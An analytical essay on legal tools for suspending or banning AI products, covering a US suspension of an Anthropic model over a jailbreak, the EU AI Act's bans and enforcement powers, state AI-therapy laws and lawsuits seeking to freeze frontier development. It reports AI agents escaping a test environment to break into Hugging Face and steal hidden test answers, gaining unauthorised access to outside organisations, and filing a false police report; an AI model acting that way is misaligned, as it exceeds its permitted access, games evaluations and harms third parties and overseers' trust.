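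Anthropic's own list is more detailed. For models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, it will give government testers early access to the model and its safeguards. It will notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks and set aside staff and computing power for joint research. It will also work with the government and other developers on a voluntary security standard. Some of this extends testing that Anthropic and the government had been doing together for nearly two years.

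Most of these promises concern models that did not yet exist, so they could not have fixed Fable 5. By suspending a product, the department obtained much of what the executive order had asked companies to offer voluntarily. Unlike the Garante's conditions, however, the promises came with no public deadlines, and it is unclear what would happen if Anthropic broke one. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) expresses the same doubt in its title, though the firm was hardly neutral, having represented Legion.

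### What the suspension and the repair cost

The new classifier made Fable 5 slightly worse for legitimate users. Anthropic admits that the classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. When that happens, the user is told, and Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, answers instead. Anthropic has not said how much more often it flags harmless requests, so nobody outside the company can weigh this drawback against the benefit.

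The cost of the suspension itself is just as uncertain. Anthropic said Fable 5 was deployed to hundreds of millions of people, but this seems to be the number who could use it, not the number who did. They had had access for only three days, and they kept Opus 4.8 and could switch to rival products. Legion told the court that Fable 5 was "integral to building and operating its platform", according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). That is a strong claim about such a new product, although the company may have planned its work around the release. No economist appears to have studied the effects of this suspension, as several did for Italy's. A similar order against a model that businesses had used for a year would do far more damage.

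The organisations using Mythos 5 may have lost more. They went without it for two weeks, and they included operators of critical infrastructure, who were using it to find flaws before attackers did. Rozenshtein also warned that barring foreign employees from the model could exclude some of the researchers best able to fix the problem.

The order may hurt Anthropic most by making customers see it as less reliable. Foreign businesses that build on an American model now know that the US government can remove it in an afternoon. Kahn reports that Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, thinks the order would make investors doubt American AI companies and encourage Chinese-born researchers to go home. Nothing published so far shows that either has happened.

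### Whether the order made anyone safer

Hoefer describes two tests a government might use to decide whether to control a model. Under the first, it would control a model only if the model lets attackers do something they could not already do with other tools. Under the second, it would control any model that has a dangerous ability, even if other available tools have it too.

The order achieved very little by the first test, if Anthropic's results are right. An attacker who lost Fable 5 on 12 June could get the same help from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 or from Kimi K2.7, and Lutnick had no obvious way to take the Chinese model offline. The order is easier to justify by the second test. Fable 5 had the abilities of Mythos behind a barrier, Amazon had found one gap in it, and someone else might have been about to find a larger one. A government that waits for proof may not act until after an attack.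 Hoefer adds that the second test is also much easier to apply, since officials do not need to know what every other model can do, and that this could tempt them to use it too widely.

The second test would justify switching a model off for a few days while experts examined the evidence. It does less to justify how this suspension ended. Fable 5 came back as the same model with one new classifier, so any undiscovered jailbreak that the classifier did not block remained. The suspension postponed that danger by 18 days, and reduced it only if people used the time to find and repair weaknesses. The one repair that Anthropic has described was for the weakness that Amazon had already found.

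Anthropic might have made that repair without an order, since developers often patch jailbreaks while a model stays online. If Sacks is right that Amodei refused, the government can claim some credit for the repair. But Anthropic says the repair blocks only routine defensive work that many other models will do.

Several kinds of evidence could settle the matter:

- Independent testers could repeat Amazon's work on the models that were available on 12 June, and try to take the technique further than Amazon did.
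- Anthropic could publish what its monitoring found about attempted cyberattacks between 9 and 12 June and after 1 July.
- The government could say whether a group linked to China really had access to Mythos, and what it did with it.
- The Glasswing partners could report how many serious flaws they were finding each week with Mythos 5, which would show what the two weeks without it cost them.

None of this appears to be public. On the available evidence, the order probably prevented few or no attacks, and the harm from interrupting the defenders' work may have outweighed any benefit.

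The order may have mattered more for later models. On 26 June, the day Lutnick partly relaxed the controls, OpenAI released its new models first to a small group of trusted partners, at the government's request. Mayer Brown, which does not name the company, quotes it as calling this a "short-term step" while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process for future releases. No licence requirement appears to have been involved, but OpenAI had just seen the government shut down a competitor's product. A staged release gives testers time to find weaknesses before the public gets access, and it avoids taking away a tool that people already depend on. It also lets officials influence who gets a new model first, without a published standard or a decision that anyone could challenge in court.

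## Bans written into law in advance: the EU AI Act and American state laws

The Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 three days after its release, and the restriction applied only to Anthropic. Legislators can instead list forbidden uses in advance, so that every company can check its product against the same list before release. The EU did this in Article 5 of its AI Act, and Nevada and Illinois did it for AI that acts as a therapist. The AI Act also gives authorities powers over products that prove dangerous after release, including frontier models.

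### The practices that Article 5 forbids

Article 5 of the EU AI Act originally prohibited eight practices. The bans took effect on 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator that banned the Cayla doll. The table summarises the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*.

| Forbidden practice | Main limit or exception |
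|---|---|
| Distorting people's decisions through subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques | Only if significant harm follows or is reasonably likely |
| Exploiting someone's age, disability or social or economic situation to distort their behaviour | The same |
| Scoring people on their social behaviour or personality | Only if the score leads to bad treatment that is disproportionate or in an unrelated setting |
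| Predicting that a person will commit a crime, based solely on a profile or personality traits | AI may support a human assessment based on facts linked to a crime |
| Building face databases by untargeted scraping of the internet or CCTV | Targeted collection is outside the ban |
| Inferring emotions at work or in education | Medical and safety uses |
| Inferring race, political opinions, religion, union membership or sexual orientation from biometric data | Labelling or filtering lawfully acquired data |
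| Police use of live facial recognition and similar systems in public places | Searches for certain victims and missing people, imminent threats to life, terrorist threats, and suspects in listed serious crimes |

Article 5 bans a shop from using AI to read its cashiers' emotions, but not its customers'. Police using live facial recognition under one of the exceptions also need a national law that allows it and approval from a court or an independent authority. In an emergency, they can start without approval but must request it within 24 hours.

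The ban on manipulation would be hard to enforce against a chatbot because few conversations leave enough evidence to prove a violation. A regulator would have to show that the chatbot used a manipulative technique, that this impaired someone's ability to make an informed decision, that the person decided differently as a result, and that significant harm followed or was likely.

The ban on scraping faces may not apply to Clearview AI, even though it describes the company's business almost exactly. According to the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act covers a foreign company if it supplies the EU market or someone uses its system's output in the EU. Clearview says it has no European customers, and the Act has no equivalent of the data protection rule that covers foreign companies monitoring people in Europe.

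A company that breaks Article 5 can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to *Chapter II*, an independent guide to the Act. Authorities could not impose these fines until August 2025, six months after the bans began. As of early December 2026, no authority appears to have announced a fine or a product withdrawal under Article 5. Companies may have dropped the banned practices, few may have engaged in them before the bans, or some authorities may have been slow to start work. Without a count of systems using these practices before and after February 2025, nobody can tell which explanation is right.

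### The new ban on sexualised images

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added two prohibitions to Article 5 of the AI Act, and companies have had to comply with them since 2 December 2026. One bans AI tools that make realistic images, video or audio depicting an identifiable person's intimate parts, or depicting the person in sexual activity, without that person's explicit consent. The other bans tools that make child sexual abuse material.

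The European Commission's draft of November 2025 contained neither ban. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, added them to its negotiating position in March 2026, two months after the uproar over Grok, and the European Parliament adopted a similar ban, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The institutions adopted the law on 8 July, and it entered into force on 27 July, according to AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator. The EU took about eleven months from the uproar to a binding ban, which is fast for EU legislation. Indonesia had blocked Grok within days, and xAI had announced its worldwide change long before the EU's ban applied.

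The ban applies to companies that supply these systems in two situations. The first is when an app's purpose is to undress people in photographs. The second, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss, is when such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result of using the system and the company has not taken reasonable and adequate safety measures. A general image generator can therefore fall under the ban even if nobody designed it for this use, and calling it a photo editor does not exempt it.

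That second test is harder to avoid, but it also gives companies less certainty. Almost any capable image generator will produce a forbidden picture if the user is inventive enough. The law sets no acceptable failure rate, so regulators and courts will have to decide how often a system can fail and still have adequate safeguards. The amendment is clearer about harmless editing. Cuatrecasas notes that changing an existing picture does not count as manipulation if it exposes no more of the person and leaves the nature of any sexual activity unchanged.

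The ban also applies to organisations that use a system to make such images, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* announcement. The Act calls these users "deployers", but its definition of the term excludes personal, non-professional activity. The ban therefore doesn't cover a man who uses AI at home to make a fake nude image of a colleague, which is left to criminal law. Article 5 also applies to developers who publish their systems as open source.

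### Powers over products already on the market

Under Article 79 of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, a national authority can order a company to correct or withdraw a risky system, and can ban the system if the company does too little. According to the Act's preamble (Springlex's copy), authorities can use the same procedure against systems that Article 5 forbids. In those cases, other member states and the Commission have 30 days to object instead of the usual three months.

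Even if a high-risk system, such as one that sorts job applicants, complies with the Act, Article 82 lets an authority require changes if the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. The 2026 amendments postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, so for now Article 79 is mainly a way to enforce the bans and the transparency rules.

A national authority is also unlikely to lead a case against ChatGPT under the Act, because the European Commission's AI Office supervises a product when the same company develops both it and the general-purpose model it is built on. Italy's data protection authority could act alone in 2023 because it was applying a different law, to a company with no European establishment.

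The Commission has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can use them in stages:

1. It talks to the company informally. The AI Office calls this a "technical compliance dialogue" and prefers to start there, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.
2. It demands documents and information.
3. It obtains access to the model and evaluates it.
4. It requests changes under Article 93. These may be steps to meet the company's legal duties or, if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a risk to the whole EU, measures to reduce that risk. The Commission may also request that the company restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
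5. It fines the company up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The Commission can skip stages, and it can fine a company for obstruction alone. The Next Web quotes Elisabetta Righini, a lawyer at Sidley Austin, as saying that refusing information, giving misleading answers and blocking an evaluation can each be punished separately.

The Commission may open a "structured dialogue" with the company before requesting a measure. If the company offers to reduce a systemic risk, Article 93 allows the Commission to make the offer binding and close the case. The model can stay online throughout, whereas Anthropic's models were offline when it made its promises to the American government in June. Under the EU procedure, the company also has a right to be heard and can challenge the Commission's decision in the EU's courts, which may cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

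Lawyers disagree about how strong these powers are. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer and member of Ireland's AI advisory council, told MLex (2026) that the AI Office cannot restrict models from the European market and that fines are the most it can impose. His first claim is hard to reconcile with Article 93, which lists restriction, withdrawal and recall. His second is closer to the truth, because the article lets the Commission "request" these measures, and a company that refuses faces a fine. The Act does not let the Commission switch off a model on a server in Virginia or order European internet providers to block it.

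A large fine would still worry a company that sells to European businesses. The Act also requires foreign providers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the EU, so the Commission should find it easier to deliver its decisions than the Greek authority did with Clearview. Political pressure may restrain the Commission more than the law does. The Next Web reports that President Trump threatened "substantial" tariffs after the EU fined Google $1 billion in July 2026 under a different law. He would probably react more strongly if the Commission tried to remove an American frontier model from Europe.

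### The planned investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. The models were trying to steal the hidden answers to a test, according to The Next Web. Anthropic then reported that a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing.

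The Commission began cautiously, by asking for information. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported in August that it had sent questions to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, cites a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the first requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

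On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays that the investigations could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies. A formal investigation would not by itself suspend any AI system, and no report suggests that the Commission is considering a withdrawal.

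### Whether the Act covers a model under test

An exemption could defeat the investigations. Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a company places a system or model on the market or puts it into service. A separate exemption covers systems and models made solely for scientific research. The Hugging Face break-in happened during a test, and *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) quotes OpenAI's report that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in it.

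One of the Commission's three possible answers is that the model was already on the market in the legal sense. The Commission told MLex that internal use might count as placing a model on the market, and according to Freshfields, its guidelines include some internal use among their examples. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), written for the evaluation group Apollo Research before the incidents, argues that the exemption covers only the period before any deployment, so it ends once a company puts a model to work internally. That reading is plausible for a model that writes a company's code every day, but less convincing for one that staff were only testing. The Act's definition of putting a system into service also refers to a company's own use "in the Union", but most of OpenAI's researchers are in California.

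Another answer relies on the last sentence of Article 2(8), which excludes real-world testing from the exemption. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risks, told MLex that the Act cannot leave a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent escapes into the real world. His position makes sense as policy, but the Act's wording fits it poorly, because the Act defines real-world testing as something a company does to gather data on how a system performs outside the laboratory, and OpenAI had intended its models to stay inside.

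The third answer does not depend on the status of the escaped model. Both companies already sold other powerful models in the EU, and the Act requires them to assess and reduce the systemic risks of those models and to report serious incidents. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the break-ins could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If a model already on sale took part, the Commission's case would be much easier, because the exemption would not cover it. Reports conflict on whether one did. MLex describes OpenAI's models as unreleased, while The Next Web says one of the two was Sol, the company's flagship. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

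The Commission plans to decide case by case. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this does not provide enough legal certainty, and that the Act would need updating if the exemption covers such escapes. He also pointed out that the danger arises once the technology exists, whether or not the public can use it. Even if the Commission withdrew every OpenAI product from the European market, OpenAI could go on testing the model that broke into Hugging Face.

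### AI therapists in Nevada and Illinois

Nevada and Illinois passed laws on AI therapy within a few months of each other in 2025. Nevada's law regulates how a company presents and designs its AI, while Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* reserves therapy for licensed professionals and applies that rule to anyone who offers therapy through AI.

Illinois also restricts the professionals themselves. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider (2025), a therapist may not let AI:

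- make therapeutic decisions independently;
- communicate with clients therapeutically;
- produce treatment plans that the therapist has not reviewed and approved;
- detect clients' emotions or mental states.

To use AI for supplementary support in a recorded session, the therapist must explain its purpose in writing and get the client's consent.

The Illinois law does not cover religious counselling, peer support, or self-help materials that do not claim to offer therapy. *An Illinois AI therapy ban* (levon003, 2025) highlights the first two exemptions, but the third is the most useful to a chatbot company. The company could keep the same model, remove the word "therapist" from its advertising and call the product self-help. Illinois could reply that the product still treats people whatever its label, since the law defines therapy to include services that "improve" mental health. But a literal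 reading of that definition would also cover a meditation app.

The Illinois Department of Financial and Professional Regulation, which also licenses therapists, enforces the law and can fine violators up to $10,000 per violation. Nevada's maximum is $15,000. According to Particle.news' *Illinois Launches Complaint-Based Enforcement of AI Therapy Ban*, the Illinois department investigates complaints from the public. This system is better suited to unlicensed human therapists, whose clients may realise that something is wrong, than to chatbots. Chatbot conversations are private, and a user who finds them comforting has no reason to complain. Rinehart (2025), in *Illinois Bans AI Therapy. Questions about Enforcement Remain*, raised doubts about enforcement in the month the governor signed the law.

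At least one company restricted its product in response. Particle.news reports that the maker of Ash, a chatbot sold for therapy, blocked users in Illinois while it waited to learn what the law required. General-purpose chatbots do not appear to have left either state, and people can still talk to ChatGPT about their depression. The laws have therefore had their clearest effect on a company that openly described its product as therapy. A specialised product may be safer than a general one, because its makers can train it for people in distress and test it with clinicians. If Ash's users moved to ChatGPT, the ban may have left them worse off, but nobody seems to have studied where they went.

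Neither state appears to have published a fine against an AI company under these laws. To test whether the laws changed the chatbots and not just their marketing, a researcher could give the same chatbots the same account of a panic attack from Illinois and from a neighbouring state, then compare the answers. Different answers would show that the companies had changed the product, while identical answers would suggest that they had changed only the marketing, or nothing.

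### Fair warning and the problem of definitions

The main argument for banning uses in advance is fairness. Companies had six months to prepare for the first Article 5 bans and about four for the ban on sexualised images, whereas Anthropic reportedly had 90 minutes to take down two models in June 2026. A published rule also applies to every company, while the order against Fable 5 left comparable models online. Advance bans also protect users, because they are less likely to lose a tool without warning and competitors are less likely to offer a product that causes the same harm.

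Critics object that companies can avoid a definition or that technology will overtake it. Both have happened to some extent. Illinois's self-help exemption gives companies a reason to relabel their products as self-help, and the original Article 5 did not mention the kind of images that Grok made. The EU started drafting the Act before ChatGPT existed, and legislators added rules for general-purpose models before they finished, but a law already in force takes longer to change than a product does.

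A broader definition is harder to avoid but gives companies less warning of what is banned. The ban on undressing apps is easy to understand, but a general image generator can easily fall outside it. Adding foreseeable misuse closes that gap, but companies must then guess which safeguards a regulator will consider adequate. The dispute over the Act's research exemption involves similar uncertainty, since even two companies with excellent legal advice cannot be sure whether it covers their tests.

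Advance bans work best when legislators can describe the harm without knowing much about the technology. A fake nude of a real person made without their consent is harmful whichever model makes it, so the rule can stay the same as models change. A rule is much harder to write for a weakness like the one Amazon reported in Fable 5. A ban on models that help with cyberattacks would also cover the tools that defenders use to find flaws, and whether a particular model is too dangerous depends on its safeguards and on what attackers can already do without it. Legislators can still set the procedure in advance, including who decides, on what evidence and with what right of reply. Articles 79 and 93 set such procedures, although no authority is known to have used either to take a product off the market.

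## Asking American courts to stop an AI product

Congress has given no US agency a general power to withdraw unsafe AI products, although national authorities in the EU have one. Florida and several campaign groups have therefore asked judges to stop such products. The leading precedent for banning a widely used digital product is the TikTok law of 2024, which the Supreme Court upheld and the government then declined to enforce.

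### The TikTok law

Congress passed the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act in April 2024 because TikTok's owner, ByteDance, is Chinese. From 19 January 2025, the act barred app stores from distributing or updating TikTok, and hosting companies from supporting it, unless ByteDance had sold it. The act did not forbid anyone to use the app. A firm that disobeyed risked a penalty of up to $5,000 for each American user who reached TikTok through its services. TikTok had about 170 million American users, so the theoretical maximum was $850 billion, a risk Apple and Google could not ignore whatever ByteDance did.

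TikTok argued that the law violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this argument on 17 January 2025. It assumed without deciding that the law restricted speech, and applied "intermediate scrutiny", which requires a law to serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and not to burden substantially more speech than necessary. Congress had justified the law on the grounds that China might collect Americans' data and might secretly manipulate what they saw. The Court relied on the concern about data collection, which was unrelated to the content of anyone's videos. TikTok had offered stricter data security instead of a sale, but the Court held that Congress could reasonably find this inadequate.

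TikTok shut down in the United States on the evening of 18 January and came back the next day, after Donald Trump, who was about to take office, promised not to punish its suppliers. The act allowed one extension of up to 90 days, but only if binding agreements for a sale were in place, and none were. Trump instead issued five orders between January and September 2025 telling the Justice Department not to enforce the law. Apple and Google kept TikTok out of their app stores until 13 February, when they had written assurances from the Attorney General. In January 2026, a year after the deadline, ByteDance moved the American app into a joint venture with mostly American investors and kept a stake of just under 20%.

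A ban on a product that half the country uses can therefore survive free-speech review, at least if Congress passes it for reasons unrelated to what people say. But it can also go unenforced. Only the Attorney General could sue under the TikTok law, so nobody else had an obvious way to make Apple or Google obey it. Enforcing a court injunction does not depend on the president, because the plaintiff who won it can return to the judge if the company disobeys.

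The act would be hard to apply to AI chatbots. It lets the president add other apps from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but only if their users can see content that other users have posted. DeepSeek's chatbot may not meet that condition, and ChatGPT is not covered because it comes from an American company.

### What a plaintiff must show for an injunction before trial

A lawsuit can take years to reach trial. A plaintiff who wants a product stopped sooner can ask for a preliminary injunction, which Florida calls a temporary injunction. It lasts until the court decides the case. In federal court the plaintiff must show that:

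1. it is likely to win the case;
2. it is likely to suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, meaning harm that money could not make good later;
3. the balance of hardship between the two sides favours an injunction;
4. an injunction would serve the public interest.

The Supreme Court set out this test in 2008, in a case about naval sonar and whales. It rejected a looser version that required only a possibility of harm.

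Few plaintiffs persuade an American court to stop an AI product. Elon Musk asked a federal judge to stop OpenAI from becoming a more conventional business, and the judge refused (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*). Musk's company xAI, now part of SpaceX, then tried to block a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. The court denied that request in March 2026 because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win its case. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge's complaint about "generalizations and hypotheticals". A plaintiff who predicts a catastrophe could easily face the same objection.

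A state that sues under its consumer-protection law has an easier task. Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act expressly allows the attorney general to seek injunctions, and Florida courts generally presume irreparable harm when a statute gives a public authority that power. The main question is then whether the company is breaking the law. Similarly, if a public authority in California shows a reasonable probability of winning, the court presumes that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the company, unless the company shows that the order would cause it grave harm.

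In 2020, California's attorney general and three cities used this rule against Uber and Lyft, and a San Francisco judge ordered both companies to stop classifying their drivers as contractors. An appeals court put the order on hold and then upheld it in October, but in November voters approved a measure that exempted the companies.

Private plaintiffs do not benefit from these presumptions. They usually also have to post a bond to cover the company's losses if the injunction turns out to be wrong, whereas a Florida judge can excuse the state from posting one. The bond for a freeze on a frontier developer could run to billions of dollars.

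### Florida's motion against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) names five OpenAI entities and the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. According to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice, helped users plan killings and offered instructions to children considering suicide.

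On 28 September the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked for a temporary injunction. Stan (2026), in *Stop calling it safe*, lists what he wants the court to order. OpenAI would have to:

- stop developing new models without independent safeguards;
- keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT;
- stop collecting data from children under 13 without their parents' consent;
- stop misrepresenting how safe, reliable and accurate ChatGPT is;
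- make ChatGPT less human-like, for example in its use of the first person, and stop it from prolonging conversations to keep people engaged.

Much of the motion's evidence concerns AI agents, which most ChatGPT users never see. The motion describes the break-in at Hugging Face, an attack on the coding service RubyGems, attempts to hack American government websites, and unauthorised access to an Australian health department site. It also cites an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) adds that most of the incidents investigated so far were not known to have caused real-world harm.

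According to Slashdot's *Florida Invokes Extinction Fears In Legal Bid To Halt OpenAI Development* (2026), which reproduces an Ars Technica report, the state's motion also cites an open letter from 1,300 AI industry employees and a warning from Paul Christiano, a researcher who had just joined OpenAI's board, that there was a meaningful risk of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". The motion argues that OpenAI has in effect endorsed the injunction by asking the government to restrain the company.

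That argument is clever but weak, because a company can want a rule for the whole industry without agreeing to stop alone while its rivals continue. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, made this point when he told Axios that the company supports policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company".

OpenAI had also just paused training of its most capable models and said it would resume only with more safeguards, so a judge might conclude that there was no emergency. Florida can answer that OpenAI can end the pause at any time, and that the company can hardly call a pause intolerable after choosing one itself.

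The motion's main weakness is that its best-supported claims do not justify its largest demand. If OpenAI advertises deceptively or collects children's data unlawfully, a court can order it to change the advertising or stop the collection. Neither violation is an obvious reason to stop engineers in San Francisco from training a model that nobody in Florida has bought or used.

Florida justifies the freeze under public nuisance, an old doctrine against interfering with rights that everyone shares, such as the use of a road or river. It calls OpenAI "the greatest public nuisance ever created by the hand of man". States have tried to extend this doctrine to dangerous products, with mixed results. Oklahoma's supreme court, for example, threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson in 2021, holding that nuisance law did not cover the sale of a lawful product. The break-ins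 fit the doctrine better than the sale of painkillers did because they harmed strangers rather than customers. But Florida says in its motion that no OpenAI agent has shut down a power grid "yet", and it would have to show that models still in development threaten the public in Florida.

The court does not appear to have ruled on the motion by early December 2026.

### The suit against five developers

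On 12 November 2026, four campaign groups, including Public Citizen, filed suit in San Francisco against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026). Such an order would presumably let people keep using the models already on sale.

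The groups rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. "Unlawful" covers violations of almost any other law, so plaintiffs can use the statute to enforce those laws too. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the groups call five practices unlawful in their complaint. These include recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones, and the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental tasks.

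Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with incidents from that summer and autumn, including one in which an Anthropic model sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. It then cites AI companies' own warnings. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has put the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25%, and Google DeepMind has published a paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity".

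Such statements are useful evidence because the companies cannot easily dismiss them as scaremongering by outsiders. But they are forecasts, some of them old (one of Altman's dates from 2015), and Amodei gave no timeframe for his. A preliminary injunction is meant to prevent harm before trial, and a 25% chance of disaster at some point is not "likely" harm in the next year or two, although a judge might accept a lower probability because the disaster would be so large. California's test allows this more readily than the federal one because its judges weigh the plaintiff's chance of winning against the harm to each side.

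One of the quotations fits the legal test unusually well. Two days before the suit, Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. This is good evidence that money could not repair such a catastrophe, but poor evidence that one is likely, because companies list remote risks in disclosures to investors to protect themselves from shareholders.

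No defendant had responded when Bot Mutiny reported on the case the next day. Their lawyers will probably start by asking which law the companies have broken. No statute forbids developing AGI. California makes it a crime to break into a computer, but the offence requires a person to act knowingly, and the companies say their agents did these things against their wishes. The groups could argue instead that releasing or testing such agents is "unfair", a looser standard that courts have never defined consistently.

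The companies can also point to California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, which requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. A business practice that the legislature has clearly permitted cannot be unfair competition. This defence may fail because the law regulates frontier development without expressly permitting it. The companies could still use the law to argue that the legislature has considered the question and chosen to require transparency rather than a freeze. Californian judges can also refuse an injunction that would draw them into complex economic policy, as this one clearly would.

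The companies are also being sued for allegedly slowing down. Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports a claim that four developers illegally agreed to do this and so reduced the value of their subscriptions. The plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking the government for regulation. A developer that privately wants a slowdown might therefore be legally safer under a court order than under an agreement with its rivals.

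### Free speech

OpenAI has used the First Amendment as a defence. After a shooting at Florida State University, the widow of one victim sued the company, alleging that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports her argument that free speech does not protect the company's conduct. Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's answers count as speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a case over a boy's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that the output of Character.AI's chatbot was speech. Even if a chatbot's answers have no speaker, users have some right to receive information.

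The TikTok ruling gives plaintiffs only limited help, because the Supreme Court deferred to Congress on national security and stressed that its decision was narrow. Neither Florida nor the campaign groups have a statute that restricts frontier models. Injunctions also face a stricter test than laws do. Even an injunction unrelated to the content of speech must burden no more speech than necessary, whereas the TikTok law only had to avoid burdening substantially more than necessary. The test is stricter because a judge's order singles out particular people, while a legislature normally has to write rules that apply to everyone.

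Florida's demands have very different chances of surviving under these rules. The demand about safety claims has the best chance, because the Constitution does not protect misleading advertising. The outcome for the freeze on development is harder to predict. Training a model is mostly engineering, so a safety requirement for it resembles a building code for a printing plant. But OpenAI could reply that the state wants to prevent the model from ever answering anyone. The demand that ChatGPT avoid the first person is the most vulnerable, because it dictates ChatGPT's wording. If a court treated the answers as OpenAI's speech, it would probably apply strict scrutiny, which requires the state to have a compelling reason and use the least restrictive means available.

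Courts have recently given states more room to protect minors. In November 2025 a federal appeals court let Florida enforce a law that keeps children under 14 off social media platforms with addictive features. Similar disputes continue in other states, and Bloomberg Law's *Tech Giants Sue California Over Social Media Access Law* (2025) reports that Meta, TikTok and Google are challenging California's limits on personalised feeds for minors. Florida's motion goes further than its social media law, because it would exclude 17-year-olds from a tool that many of them use for schoolwork, a restriction the legislature has not voted for.

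xAI's appeal over training data may clarify which test applies to AI companies. IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* explains that the company also relies on the Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments, but the First Amendment argument has the widest implications. According to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, the company wants strict scrutiny, while the lower court applied an intermediate test. If a bare duty to publish a summary had to meet strict scrutiny, a judge would probably be even more reluctant to stop a model's release.

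### Federal preemption

Federal law overrides conflicting state law, a rule called preemption. OpenAI moved Florida's case to federal court in July, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026), and tried to keep it there using a special form of the rule, complete preemption. Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026) reports that the federal court sent the case back in September because complete preemption did not apply. The ruling settled only which court should hear the case, so OpenAI can still argue in state court that federal law overrides particular claims.

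Its best target is probably the claim about children's data, because the federal children's privacy act bars states from imposing inconsistent liability. Some federal courts have allowed state claims that only repeat the federal duties, so Florida may be able to keep this claim if it seeks no more than the act requires.

Congress has passed no statute on frontier models that the rest of the case could conflict with. The White House has asked for one, and its legislative recommendations of March 2026 include "Preempting Cumbersome State AI Laws" (Rinkerman, 2026). Neither a recommendation nor an executive order that merely expresses a preference for light regulation overrides state law. If Congress passed a broad preemption law, it might remove the basis for lawsuits and for state rules such as those on AI therapy in Illinois and Nevada.

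States also have limited room to act on national security. Montana banned TikTok in 2023, but a federal judge blocked the ban before it took effect. He found that it probably violated the First Amendment and intruded on foreign affairs, which belong to the federal government. Five months after his ruling, Congress passed its own TikTok ban, which survived in court. Florida has been careful to present its case as one about consumers and public safety, but a freeze on a leading American developer would affect competition with China, and the federal government might well intervene on that ground.

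### Standing

A plaintiff needs standing, which means a sufficient stake in the dispute. Florida can show this fairly easily because its statute authorises the attorney general to sue. Customers can have standing too, as Legion LegalTech argued when it sued to restore Fable 5.

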